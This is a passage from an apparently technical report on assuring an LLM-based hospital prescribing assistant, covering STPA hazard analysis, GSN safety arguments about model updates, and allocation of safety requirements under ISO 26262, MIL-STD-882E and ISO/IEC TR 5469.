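- **H-2:** A patient urgently needs a drug, and the ward has no approved order for it.

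H-1 won't always harm the patient, since a nurse might, for example, notice a slow pulse and withhold the digoxin. H-2 is on the list because without it, an assistant that never produced an order would count as the safest.

The analyst turns each hazard around to get a **safety constraint**, a condition that the system has to satisfy. Constraints can also cover what must happen if the hazard arises anyway. H-1 gives one of each:

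- **SC-1:** Every approved order must suit the patient's present condition.
- **SC-2:** If an approved order does not suit the patient's present condition, the hospital must discover this and stop the order before the ward gives the drug.

Neither constraint mentions a pharmacist or software. Leveson and Thomas warn that engineers who choose a solution this early may overlook better ones.

### The control structure

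The next step is a **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what. Each controller sends **control actions** down to a process and receives **feedback** from it. Controllers can be people, software or organisations, and those with more authority appear higher in the diagram. For example, air traffic control appears above the pilots, who appear above the aircraft's automation.

Every controller has a **process model** (unrelated to AI models), which is its internal picture of whatever it controls. A pilot's process model can be wrong because nobody has explained how a subsystem differs from an earlier version. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem with the 737 MAX crashes. Software can also have a wrong process model. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, sensors registered the vibration as a landing. The software shut down the engines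 40 metres above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h, according to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024).

Thomas also lists four conditions for control, from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to determine the state of the process, and a model of the process. The last two depend on feedback, so an analyst checks the feedback each controller receives as well as the actions it can take.

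A simplified control structure for the assistant looks like this as a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of pharmacy | Pharmacists and the use of the assistant | Set staffing and procedures; suspend the assistant | Workload figures, error reports |
| Software team | The model and the software around it | Write the prompt; set permissions; choose the version | Logs, drafts that pharmacists corrected |
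| Pharmacist | Orders that reach the ward | Approve, correct or reject a draft | The draft; the latest kidney result on file, with its date |
| Doctor | The model | Request a draft | Notice of approval or rejection |
| Model | The draft order | Submit a draft | Retrieved patient facts, result of submission |

A control action in an STPA control structure may not be followed. For example, the hospital might prompt the model to check kidney function before drafting any order for digoxin. That instruction is a control action, and the analyst has to consider what happens if the model doesn't follow it. The analyst also has to consider what happens if the pharmacists don't follow the head of pharmacy's procedures.

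In the table, no controller receives a test result that arrives after the pharmacist has approved an order, so none can enforce SC-2.

### Unsafe control actions and a stale record

An **unsafe control action** is a control action, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | Example in the hospital | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
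| Not provided | The pharmacist does not approve an antibiotic for a patient with a severe infection | H-2 |
| Provided | The pharmacist approves a full dose of digoxin while the patient's kidneys are failing | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pharmacist approves an urgent drug hours after the patient needed it | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | After a breakdown, the head of pharmacy ends the assistant's suspension before the record system is up to date | H-1 |

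The last kind applies only to actions that have a duration, so the example is a suspension rather than an approval, which takes one click. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action fits one of them. An analyst may still miss examples, because even for approvals alone, the context could be any combination of drug, dose and illness.

The context has to describe what is actually true, here that the patient's kidneys are failing. If the analyst wrote "approves the dose while wrongly believing that the kidneys are healthy", the description would already include one possible cause, and the analyst might not look for others.

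The analyst must also keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists. For example, "The model submits a full dose of digoxin while the patient's kidneys are failing" stays even though a pharmacist reviews every draft, because in the worst case the pharmacist misses the error.

Finally, the analyst writes **loss scenarios**, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe action might have no effect, as when the pharmacist lowers a dose but the record system keeps the original.

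In the following scenario, a pharmacist could still approve the digoxin even though the improved approval screen loads the latest kidney result and its correct date from the record system.

At 8 a.m., a nurse takes blood from a patient whose kidneys began to fail overnight. The laboratory is busy and won't enter the result until 11. At 9, a doctor asks the assistant to restart her digoxin. The retrieval layer fetches the latest kidney result on file, a normal one from yesterday, and the model drafts the usual dose. The pharmacist sees the same result on the approval screen, considers a day-old test recent enough, and approves the order. Nobody rechecks the order when the new result is entered at 11, and ward staff give her the drug at noon.

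Although no component failed and every date was correct, the late result left the pharmacist with an outdated process model. This led to the unsafe approval, then to an order that did not suit the patient (H-1), and then to the harm (L-1).

The scenario points to two missing pieces of feedback. The approval screen does not show that a blood test is under way, and nobody hears about a new result that makes an approved order dangerous. The analyst can turn each into a constraint:

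- The approval screen must show any pending kidney test before a pharmacist can approve digoxin.
- A result that shows failing kidneys must send the patient's affected orders back to a pharmacist.

The interface matrix also included a new result that arrives after the query. STPA adds how that result affects the person making the decision and what should happen next. The second constraint lets the hospital enforce SC-2, which a better approval screen alone would not do.

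Correct feedback might not be enough either. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to clinicians who use AI to help diagnose patients. It considers factors such as misleading explanations and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The hospital's analyst would therefore need to add a scenario in which the screen shows that the patient's kidneys are failing and the pharmacist trusts the draft anyway.

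STPA is less helpful for finding flaws inside the model. Analysts can treat the model much as they treat a person, specifying what it must not do and what information it needs without knowing exactly how it decides. If the model receives the right kidney result and still drafts the full dose, the analyst can record an inadequate control algorithm, STPA's term for a flaw in how a controller chooses its actions. But nobody at the hospital can find the flaw in the weights and correct it. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as a single component only appears to simplify the analysis, because it combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions into one.

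### Giving up control

If a system's boundary is drawn around what a party controls, that party can shorten its list of hazards by giving up control. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer can no longer update the copies, see how people use them or withdraw them. On a narrow reading of the boundary rule, whatever happens on other people's computers is outside the developer's system. A competitor that keeps its model on its own servers can still monitor and change it, so the competitor's list of hazards is longer, even though the first developer may have made harm harder to prevent.

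Companies can also shift responsibility to others without handing over anything else. Kroll and colleagues note that the car industry once blamed crashes on reckless drivers, and they argue that some approaches to AI safety similarly make operators and users responsible for noticing and controlling risks.

The objection is weaker if the analyst considers when the developer had control. Before release, the developer could decide whether to publish the weights. An analysis done at that point should include this decision and assume the worst about what people will do with the copies.

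A more general approach in STPA is to add controllers above the developer. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a regulated industry, the control structure extends up through company management to regulators and legislatures, with separate hierarchies for developing and operating the system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to systems that use machine learning, also counts training, human oversight and government regulation as controllers. If the boundary includes a regulator, the regulator may be able to permit, forbid or set conditions on the developer's decision to publish. The developer remains part of this larger system even after giving up control of the copies.

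This works only if the regulator has enough control. Thomas's four conditions require it to have a way to affect the process and a way to find out what is happening. It may have both before a release but be unable to find or change the copies afterwards. STPA also doesn't oblige anyone to draw the larger structure, so a developer analysing its own product can stop at the edge of its organisation unless a law, a contract or a customer requires more.

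A hospital that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers can keep the approved version for as long as it likes, because no provider can change it unannounced. But the hospital also takes over the monitoring and repair that a provider would otherwise do, so this work moves from the developer's system boundary into the hospital's.

### Recent analyses of AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied STPA to AI systems with boundaries of very different sizes. Most of this work identifies how harm could happen without measuring how often it does. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), for example, found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same ideas to loss of control over AI and points out that a loss can occur even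 when every component in the control loop works properly.

One of the narrower boundaries encloses an AI agent and its tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that developers use STPA to find hazards, then enforce the resulting constraints through information flow control, which tracks where data comes from and restricts where it can go. A tool's output often becomes part of the model's context and can then influence everything the model does afterwards. In the prescribing assistant, an outdated kidney result could therefore affect several later drafts. With such controls, the hospital could block any digoxin draft based on an outdated result, whatever the model wrote. The design's value in practice remains to be seen.

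*Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes a person within the boundary of its AI-assisted hazard analysis tool. The controllers are the language model, the software that validates its output, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls exports and an engineer on call. The analysis derives a safety constraint from each hazard. For instance, if the hazard were an unlogged call to the model, the constraint would be that the tool must log every call.

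The June 2026 study *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* draws its boundary around an AI developer's entire organisation. The process under control is the company's internal use of its own models. The researchers reconstructed a generic company from public documents, including safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation, so their analysis does not describe any particular developer. They combined three methods:

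- **Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA)** treats the published documents as a concept of operations and looks for missing or inconsistent responsibilities and feedback.
- **STPA** examines how control actions in the intended structure could become unsafe. The controllers are a safety and security function, the company's software engineers and an AI coding agent, and the process at the bottom is the company's codebase.
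- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** examines how ordinary variations in people's work and the system's behaviour could combine to cause harm without any single failure.

The researchers treat society as a higher-level stakeholder, affected by what the company produces but outside the system. All six losses in their analysis are losses to the company, such as stolen intellectual property, lost revenue and loss of control over its own infrastructure. They leave loss of life to an analysis at the level of society, arguing that combining the two levels would make the boundary unclear and the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements.

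The list of losses is short because the researchers took the developer and its executives as the stakeholders. The boundary rule allows a longer list. The nuclear plant's engineers, for example, count deaths in the city as a loss even though the city is outside their system. The researchers acknowledge that drawing boundaries and identifying losses both involve judgement, and that other analysts might produce a different control structure from the same documents.

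*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a much taller control structure. The study examined software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The software applies rules that people have translated from the law, so it is far simpler than a general-purpose model. Eight people from the city government, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations took part. Six of them annotated maps of the system, which the researchers merged and used for an STPA. The resulting structure extends from the caseworkers through the city's aldermen and council to a national ministry and both houses of parliament.

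In one of their loss scenarios, which closely resembles the hospital's, the software uses outdated information about a citizen. The caseworker trusts the software because it seems simply to apply the law, and the citizen wrongly loses benefits. A participant suggested that time pressure and having to justify any disagreement in writing might also discourage caseworkers from overruling the software. A hospital could create the same problem by letting pharmacists approve a draft with one click but requiring an explanation for every rejection.

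In another scenario, the people with authority to correct the software never learn that it needs correcting. The city's assessment gave no error rate and described errors as too marginal to quantify. If staff deal with each complaint separately, nobody may notice a pattern or ask the developer for a change. De Troya and colleagues present these scenarios as possibilities, not observed events. But the second weakens the reply about higher controllers, because a council or ministry that receives no error figures can't control errors, however much authority it has.

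The participants did not include benefit applicants, who are affected by the decisions but do not control them. One of the ombudsman's staff said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

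## Context and assumptions in Goal Structuring Notation

STPA gives the hospital a list of hazards and safety constraints, but someone still has to convince a sceptical reader that the finished system meets those constraints. Many engineers draw the safety case's argument as a diagram in **Goal Structuring Notation** (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, now maintains the notation and defines it in full in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

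In a GSN diagram, claims run down the middle, and boxes at the sides contain the argument's context and assumptions about the system and its surroundings. The side boxes therefore contain most of the description of the system boundary.

### Six elements and two relations

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, which must be true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | An explanation of how lower claims support a higher one |
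| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Rounded box | A reference to a document, or a short statement, that sets the scope of a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the argument relies on without supporting it |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. **SupportedBy** has a solid head and runs down from a claim to the claims or evidence beneath it. **InContextOf** has a hollow head and runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. GSN forbids loops, so a claim can't support itself, even indirectly.

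An author who places three goals under a fourth asserts that the three together establish it. That assertion may be wrong, and SCSC stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

### How context and assumptions pass down

Contexts "define or constrain the scope over which the claim is made" (clause 1:2.2.11). In the GSN standard's running example, the claim is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate within a particular plant. Three contexts refer the reader to descriptions of the press, its operation and the plant, so the argument doesn't cover the same press in another plant.

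SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a goal limits the claim to circumstances in which the assumption is true. An assumption attached to a strategy concerns the reasoning. For example, an author who argues for safety one hazard at a time might assume that the list of hazards is complete. If a hazard is missing from the list, the conclusion could be wrong even if every listed hazard is under control.

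Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the element they are attached to, so the author doesn't need to repeat them. This keeps diagrams short, but a large argument can cover many pages, and someone who reviews only the page with the test reports may miss an assumption on the first page.

A justification does not pass down to lower claims, because it only explains why the author included a claim or worded it in a certain way, and doesn't change what the claim means. If the same reason applies to a lower claim, the author has to state it or link to it again.

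Authors sometimes mistakenly put evidence or assumptions in a context. In one of the standard's examples, a claim about a failure rate has as its context a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. The fault tree is evidence, so it belongs in a solution. In another example, the context states that the system has no common mode failures, which should be an assumption. This matters because a reviewer who would question a statement labelled as an assumption may treat it as background when it is labelled as context.

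### An argument for the prescribing assistant

Here is a small GSN argument for the configured system, with the pharmacist outside the boundary:

| Label | Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The assistant seldom sends the pharmacist a draft with an unsuitable dose | – |
| C1 | Context | Assistant: the configured system in the hospital's configuration record, with model version 7 | G1 |
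| C2 | Context | Operating context: adult wards, while a pharmacist is on duty | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The provider will not change the model without 30 days' notice | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each part that can affect the dose | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | The retrieval layer nearly always fetches the patient's latest results | S1 |
| G3 | Goal | Given the right facts, the model seldom drafts an unsuitable dose | S1 |
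| G4 | Goal | The dose-limit checker blocks every draft above the drug's maximum | S1 |
| Sn1, Sn2, Sn3 | Solutions | Test reports on the retrieval layer, model version 7 and the checker | G2, G3 and G4 respectively |

The system definition (C1) lists what is inside the boundary, the operating context (C2) describes the environment, and A1 is a scoping assumption about the provider. All three apply to everything below G1. The claim about the model (G3) depends heavily on the assumption about updates, although its text doesn't mention them.

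### What a system definition asserts

Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*, asks what an author asserts by attaching a system definition to a claim. There are at least three possible answers, which for the hospital would be:

- **The real system matches the definition.** The software that doctors are using is the one in the configuration record, including version 7 of the model.
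- **The definition identifies the subject.** The argument is about this assistant and not another one.
- **The definition is a document to consult.** A reader who wants details can find them in the configuration record.

The only claim in the context that somebody has to check is that the real system matches its definition, because the argument is unsound if that claim is false. Text that just identifies the subject is neither true nor false. Graydon calls the effect of pointing to a document "indeterminate", because readers could treat anything in it as part of the argument.

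When reviewers interpret a context differently, a necessary check can be missed. In one of Graydon's examples, a reviewer thinks a hazard list attached as context merely explains the term "hazard list", and so doesn't check whether the list is complete. A second reviewer, working on a lower part of the argument, assumes somebody has already checked. The system may then enter service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed.

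The same could happen with the hospital's operating context. One reviewer might think that "while a pharmacist is on duty" only limits what the argument covers, and another might take it as a confirmed fact about the hospital. Neither would then find out whether doctors can use the assistant at night when no pharmacist is there. An argument with no clear system definition, such as Google DeepMind's published safety case, is even harder to review.

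The standard does not settle whether to read a system definition as a claim that the system matches it. Graydon points out that the first version forbade using context to support a claim, which seems to rule out that reading. Version 3 keeps the rule but also describes a contextual statement as making an assertion. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, a guide to converting GSN diagrams into a common data format, converts explanatory context into a claim and context that refers to a document into a reference. A software tool can store both kinds, but a reviewer still doesn't know how much of a referenced document the author is vouching for.

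### Graydon's proposed definition

Graydon proposes that contexts should only explain terms. Each context has the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its meaning. Readers judge the argument as though Y replaced X in the goal and in everything that supports it within the same module. Argument writers may not give a term two meanings in the same place or define it using itself. They should also avoid terms whose ordinary meaning could mislead, so "credible hazards" becomes "identified credible hazards" if the list of hazards might be incomplete.

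Anything that could be false has to go elsewhere in the argument. In Graydon's revised argument for an insulin pump, the completeness of the hazard log becomes a goal, which needs its own support.

If the hospital substitutes its system definition into its top claim, the claim becomes "The configured system in the hospital's configuration record, with model version 7, seldom sends the pharmacist a draft with an unsuitable dose." This could remain true after the hospital starts using version 8, so the hospital needs another goal stating that the system in use is the one in the record. Graydon's pump definition covers the device "as shipped to wholesalers", which works for a product that doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a hosted model can change later.

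Graydon acknowledges that the proposal makes diagrams wordier and that very few published examples exist to test it against. The extra words seem worthwhile for a system boundary, because writing them requires the author to separate what the system is from what the hospital hopes will stay true of it.

### Confidence arguments about context

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* keeps the broader use of context and adds an argument for trusting it. Hawkins, Kelly, Graydon and a fourth author published it three years before Graydon's proposal. The paper divides a safety case into a safety argument, which explains how the system controls its hazards, and a **confidence argument**, which gives reasons to believe the safety argument. A black square on a link, called an **assurance claim point**, shows where a confidence argument applies.

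The confidence argument for a context has to show that the information is appropriate to the system and its use, and that it is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws. It includes the reasons for believing this, the remaining doubts and the reasons those doubts are acceptable.

The standard applies this to the design document for an insulin pump. One doubt about the document's trustworthiness is that the word processor might have corrupted it. The counterargument is that nobody has reported such faults and that tests of the pump should reveal an error in the document. One doubt about the document's appropriateness is that a patient might have altered the pump, so that the document no longer describes it. The counterargument is that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

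Graydon later objected that this approach hides two claims in every context: that the document is the kind of thing its name suggests, and that it has every property the argument below depends on. If contexts only explain terms, they can't be true or false and need no confidence argument. Reviewers can instead question the claims that use those terms.

SCSC nevertheless added assurance claim points to Version 3. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides, lists assumptions among the elements that can have one, but the standard itself allows them only on links and on elements that refer to a document, such as contexts and solutions. An author can still put one on the link to an assumption, although an assumption supported by an argument is no longer really unsubstantiated.

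With either approach, someone at the hospital would have to check the configuration record. A confidence argument keeps the main diagram simpler. But the model could change after the review, so the claim that the record matches the running system probably belongs in the main argument, where staff are more likely to see it.

### What collapses when the model changes

Suppose the provider replaces version 7 with version 8 overnight, without notice. The assumption about updates (A1) is now false.

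The test report on version 7 is still accurate, but it describes a model that the hospital no longer uses. SCSC's advice to reviewers gives test evidence from an earlier software version as an example of a relevance problem. The claim about the model (G3) therefore loses its support. The claim about the dose-limit checker (G4) is still supported, because the checker compares each dose with its table whichever model wrote the draft. The claim about the retrieval layer (G2) is also still supported, provided the layer chooses what to fetch without using the model.

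The top claim needs all three, so it loses its support too. The hospital no longer has evidence about doses that are below the maximum but wrong for the patient, such as the usual dose of digoxin for someone whose kidneys are failing.

The top claim may still be true, because version 8 might draft better orders than version 7. But the hospital has lost its reason for believing the claim, and may not realise this because the diagram has not changed.

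### Testing a scoping assumption

Reviewers can look for such weaknesses before an assumption fails. SCSC's review criteria are meant for whole arguments, but two of them, on dependency and on overly narrow definitions, also work for a single assumption. The other questions below adapt Graydon's distinction between definitions and claims, the confidence arguments of Hawkins and colleagues, and *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024).

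| Question | Answer for the assumption about model updates |
|---|---|
| Could it be false, or does it only define a term? | It could be false, because the provider could change the model without notice |
| What would lose its support if it were false? | The claim about the model, and so the top claim |
| Do several pieces of evidence depend on it? | Yes, if the team tested both the prompt and the model's medical knowledge on version 7 |
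| Is it so narrow that the claim becomes useless? | No, but assuming that the model will never change would be too narrow |
| Has anybody looked for evidence against it? | The hospital could search the provider's history for unannounced changes |
| Would anybody notice if it became false? | Possibly not, since pharmacists see only individual drafts |

SCSC gives "The system is safe on Tuesdays" as an example of a claim that is too narrow. It might be true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to approve the system for use on other days.

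The answers to the second and last questions matter most together. If the top claim depends on an assumption whose failure nobody would notice, the hospital shouldn't leave it as an assumption.

### Turning the assumption into a monitored claim

Fenn and colleagues propose **operational claim points**, which mark the places where a safety argument depends on what happens after a system enters service. Each leads to a separate argument based on evidence from operation. In their example, the claim that an insulin pump is safe for routine use depends on patients continuing to use it as the designers expected. Hospitals can support this with written procedures and audits, and with training and regular check-ups for patients who use the pump at home. The example illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works in service.

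The hospital could similarly replace its assumption about updates with a claim that it will detect a harmful change and suspend the assistant. To support this claim, the submission tool could compare each draft's version number with the one in the configuration record and block the draft if they differ. This check works only if the provider changes the number whenever it changes the model. The software team could also run 200 test requests every night, drawn from a pool that version 7 answered correctly, and suspend the assistant if any answer contains an unsuitable dose.

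If a new model gets a proportion *p* of such requests wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance that *n* tests reveal at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 200 tests, the team has about an 87% chance of noticing the deterioration if the model gets one request in 100 wrong, but only an 18% chance if it gets one in 1,000 wrong. Repeating the same 200 requests every night would add little, because the model would probably make the same mistakes each time. With fresh requests every night, the team would run 1,400 tests in a week and have about a 75% chance of noticing the smaller deterioration.

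When evidence doesn't fully cover a claim, SCSC advises the author to weaken the claim and then check every higher claim that depends on it. The hospital might therefore weaken its goal to "If a change to the model makes at least one draft in 100 unsuitable, the hospital will probably suspend the assistant within a day." The pharmacist's review still has to protect patients until the assistant is suspended.

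This goal needs its own assumption, that the test requests resemble real ones. The hospital can check this without relying on the provider, by comparing the test requests with what doctors ask for. It should still record the provider's promise of notice, as contractors record their neighbours' guarantees under Defence Standard 00-056, because 30 days' warning is much better than finding out the next morning.

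### Challenges

Version 3 also introduced a **dialectic extension**, which lets people add objections to the diagram. A goal or solution can challenge any element or link, including a context or an assumption, through a dashed arrow. If the challenge succeeds, a cross marks its target as defeated. A further challenge can defeat the first one, which restores the original target. SCSC's slides connect the extension with Haddon-Cave, who led the 2009 Nimrod Review and criticised bias in safety cases.

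Suppose a pharmacist notices on Monday that the drafts read differently. The software team compares them with Sunday's and uses the comparison to challenge the assumption about updates. The provider replies with a log showing that version 7 ran throughout. If the log is reliable, it defeats the challenge, and the team has to look for another cause, such as a change to the hospital's own prompt.

An objector has to challenge the right part of the argument. If the provider did change the model, the test report on version 7 would still be accurate, so the team should challenge the link between the report and the claim about the model. When several goals support one claim, their links count as a single step and can't be challenged separately. The author has to put a strategy between the claim and the goals, which an objector can then challenge. A reviewer could challenge the hospital's strategy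 of covering "each part that can affect the dose" because it leaves out the submission tool, which might drop the unit from a dose.

SCSC leaves experts to judge how far a defeat affects the rest of the argument, and advises them to record their reasons. In one of its examples, a claim loses one of its three supporting goals and still holds, but with weaker support. The hospital's top claim would also be defeated if the claim about the model were, because the other two claims don't show that a dose suits the patient.

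Hawkins (2025) argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that a better process for producing safety cases would reduce confirmation bias more than new notations would. This seems right for scoping assumptions, since a diagram can't show assumptions that nobody has thought of.

### Context that software can check

The meaning of context in GSN is still under discussion. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lists the scope of context and its effect on claims among the issues in interpreting the notation. Other researchers have made parts of GSN machine-readable.

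*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the binding parts of Version 3 into a form that software can search and reason about, with 58 logical rules. Under one rule, if an assumption is marked invalid, the software marks every claim made in its context invalid too. Engineers can also search for claims by their context, and one sample query finds goals whose context refers to a "GPT" model. The hospital could search for "version 7" to find every claim it needs to review after an update. If it also connected the software to its version check, the software could mark the assumption invalid when an unexpected version number appeared, without anyone editing the diagram.

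Another rule goes too far, because the software marks claims as untrue if they depend on an untrue assumption, but the hospital's top claim might still be true under version 8. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues also acknowledge that the software does not check whether the statements in a diagram make sense. It can work out what follows if the provider breaks its promise, but somebody or something still has to discover the breach.

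A context can also contain a formal specification. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) gives an example in which the top claim is that, whenever an alarm occurs in a mathematical model of a system, the system eventually reaches a safe state. The context contains the exact formula that a program checks against the model. Reviewers can't disagree about what the formula means, but they still need evidence that the real system behaves like the model. The hospital could specify its dose-limit checker this way because the checker only compares two numbers, but it would be much harder to write a formula for whether a dose suits a patient.

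## Allocating safety requirements when one element is general-purpose

The safety argument for the prescribing assistant includes separate claims about the retrieval layer, the model and the dose-limit checker. Before anyone can test those claims, engineers have to decide what each part must do. They do this by dividing a requirement on the whole system among its elements, a step called **allocation**.

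### From one requirement to several

Suppose the hospital requires that no digoxin draft reach the pharmacist with a dose too high for the patient's present kidney function. The software team might allocate the work like this:

| Element | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval layer | Fetch the latest kidney result, by date of blood test | Tests on invented records |
| Model | Draft a dose within the hospital's kidney dosing table | Test requests |
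| Submission tool | Pass on the drug, dose and unit unchanged | Code review and tests |
| Dose-limit checker | Block any dose above the table's maximum for that kidney result | Code review and tests |

The last row asks more of the checker than it does now, because so far it has only one maximum per drug.

The team then records **traceability** links, which connect each requirement to the one it came from and to the code and tests that satisfy it. If a new guideline lowers the safe dose of digoxin, the team follows the links down to everything it has to change. An engineer who wants to delete a slow date comparison can follow the links up to learn which patients the comparison protects. The team can also use the links to find unfinished requirements, which have no code, and code that may do something nobody asked for because it has no requirement.

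Links between requirements don't show that the requirements are sufficient together. All four could be met while the laboratory still takes three hours to enter a blood test, because nobody gave the laboratory a requirement.

### Splitting an integrity level

In ISO 26262, a safety requirement inherits the integrity level (ASIL) of the safety goal it serves, and the highest levels are expensive to meet. Part 9, which BSI's *Road vehicles* (2018) reproduces, therefore allows **ASIL decomposition**, in which engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, at least one at a lower level. If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels must add up to the old one. A requirement at D can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM.

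In a steer-by-wire car, two controllers developed to level B might replace one developed to level D. Each must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, both must be developed to level D.

exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, a certification company's guide, concedes that the vocabulary here can be confusing. Independence excludes common causes, as when one dead power supply stops both controllers. It also excludes cascading failures, as when one faulty controller floods the network and silences the other. The standard's other term, "freedom from interference", covers only cascading failures.

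Using the car industry's scheme, the hospital rated the digoxin error ASIL C. Nobody at the hospital could apply special safety measures to the model, so one option is to leave it at QM and develop the checker to ASIL C. The checker would then have to prevent the overdose alone, which the present one can't do because the usual dose of digoxin is below its maximum.

A checker that adjusts for kidney function could do it. But if it takes the kidney result from the retrieval layer, one stale result can cause errors in both the model and the checker, and the split fails. Giving the checker its own connection to the patient record system helps, but both parts still depend on the dates in the record. The hospital would have to hold that part of the record system to level C as well, or stop claiming that the model and the checker are independent.

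### Control categories in MIL-STD-882E

The American defence standard MIL-STD-882E grades software by how much control it has. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of many similar valves, but most software is written for one application and has no such records. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, quotes the standard's conclusion that reliability figures for software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware".

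| Category | Software's control | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls something hazardous, and nothing can reliably step in | A model sets the rate of an infusion pump |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | A model's orders go straight to the ward, and a pharmacist can recall them |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else completes, with redundant, independent protection against each hazard | A model's drafts pass through two independent checks |
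| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | A model summarises a patient's history |
| 5. No safety impact | None | A model writes the staff newsletter |

The category and the severity of the possible accident together give a criticality index, which determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software.

The assistant looks like category 3, but that category requires redundant protection against each hazard. The checker and the pharmacist can both catch a dose above the general maximum, but only the pharmacist can catch one that is below the maximum and still wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. Category 2 therefore seems more accurate for this second hazard. Because the patient could die, category 3 gives an index of 2, and category 2 gives an index of 1, the most demanding. Index 2 calls for analysis of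 the software's requirements, architecture and design, and index 1 adds analysis of its code.

That work would reveal little about a general-purpose model, because the program that runs it is ordinary code that does the same kinds of calculation for every request, and no line of it concerns digoxin. The standard doesn't forbid using software that nobody has analysed properly, but contractors record its contribution to risk as high for index 1 or serious for index 2, and the program manager has to decide what to do about it.

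### Software bought off the shelf

Buyers of ordinary software often lack its design documents too. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind ISO 26262, offers three routes for existing software. The buyer can show that the supplier developed it to the standard, that it has a good enough record in use, or that a later assessment makes up for the missing development evidence.

A hospital is unlikely to find a general-purpose model developed to IEC 61508. Evidence from the model's past use is more promising, because the hospital can assess it without knowing the model's internals. If 3,000 independent requests produce no dangerous draft, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous drafts is below 1 in 1,000. But this evidence applies only to the same version of the model, used under similar conditions. The hospital therefore can't include the provider's billions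 of conversations about other things, and it has to start counting again after each update.

The assessment route requires the buyer to show that functions it doesn't need won't interfere with safety, a condition that is hard to meet with a general-purpose model. Engineers can switch off many of an operating system's unused functions. Nearly everything a general-purpose model can do is unnecessary for prescribing, and the hospital can make the model less likely to do those things but can't remove its ability to do them.

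### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies such components by both how a system uses AI and how far engineers can assure the technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition of the report as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Hospital example |
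|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, able to make its decisions automatically | A second model blocks dangerous drafts |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, unable to make its decisions | A model looks for faults in the checker |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model generates the checker's blocking rules |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A model suggests tests for the checker |
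| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The model writes the drafts |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated so that it has no effect on it | A model on a separate computer summarises research |

Engineers can develop and review **Class I** technology using existing functional safety standards. For **Class II**, those standards leave gaps that additional methods can fill. For **Class III**, no adequate methods were known when the report was published. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries beneath a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

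At level D, existing methods of reducing risk suffice for any class, because the AI can't affect the safety function. At every other level, the report gives no adequate set of methods for Class III.

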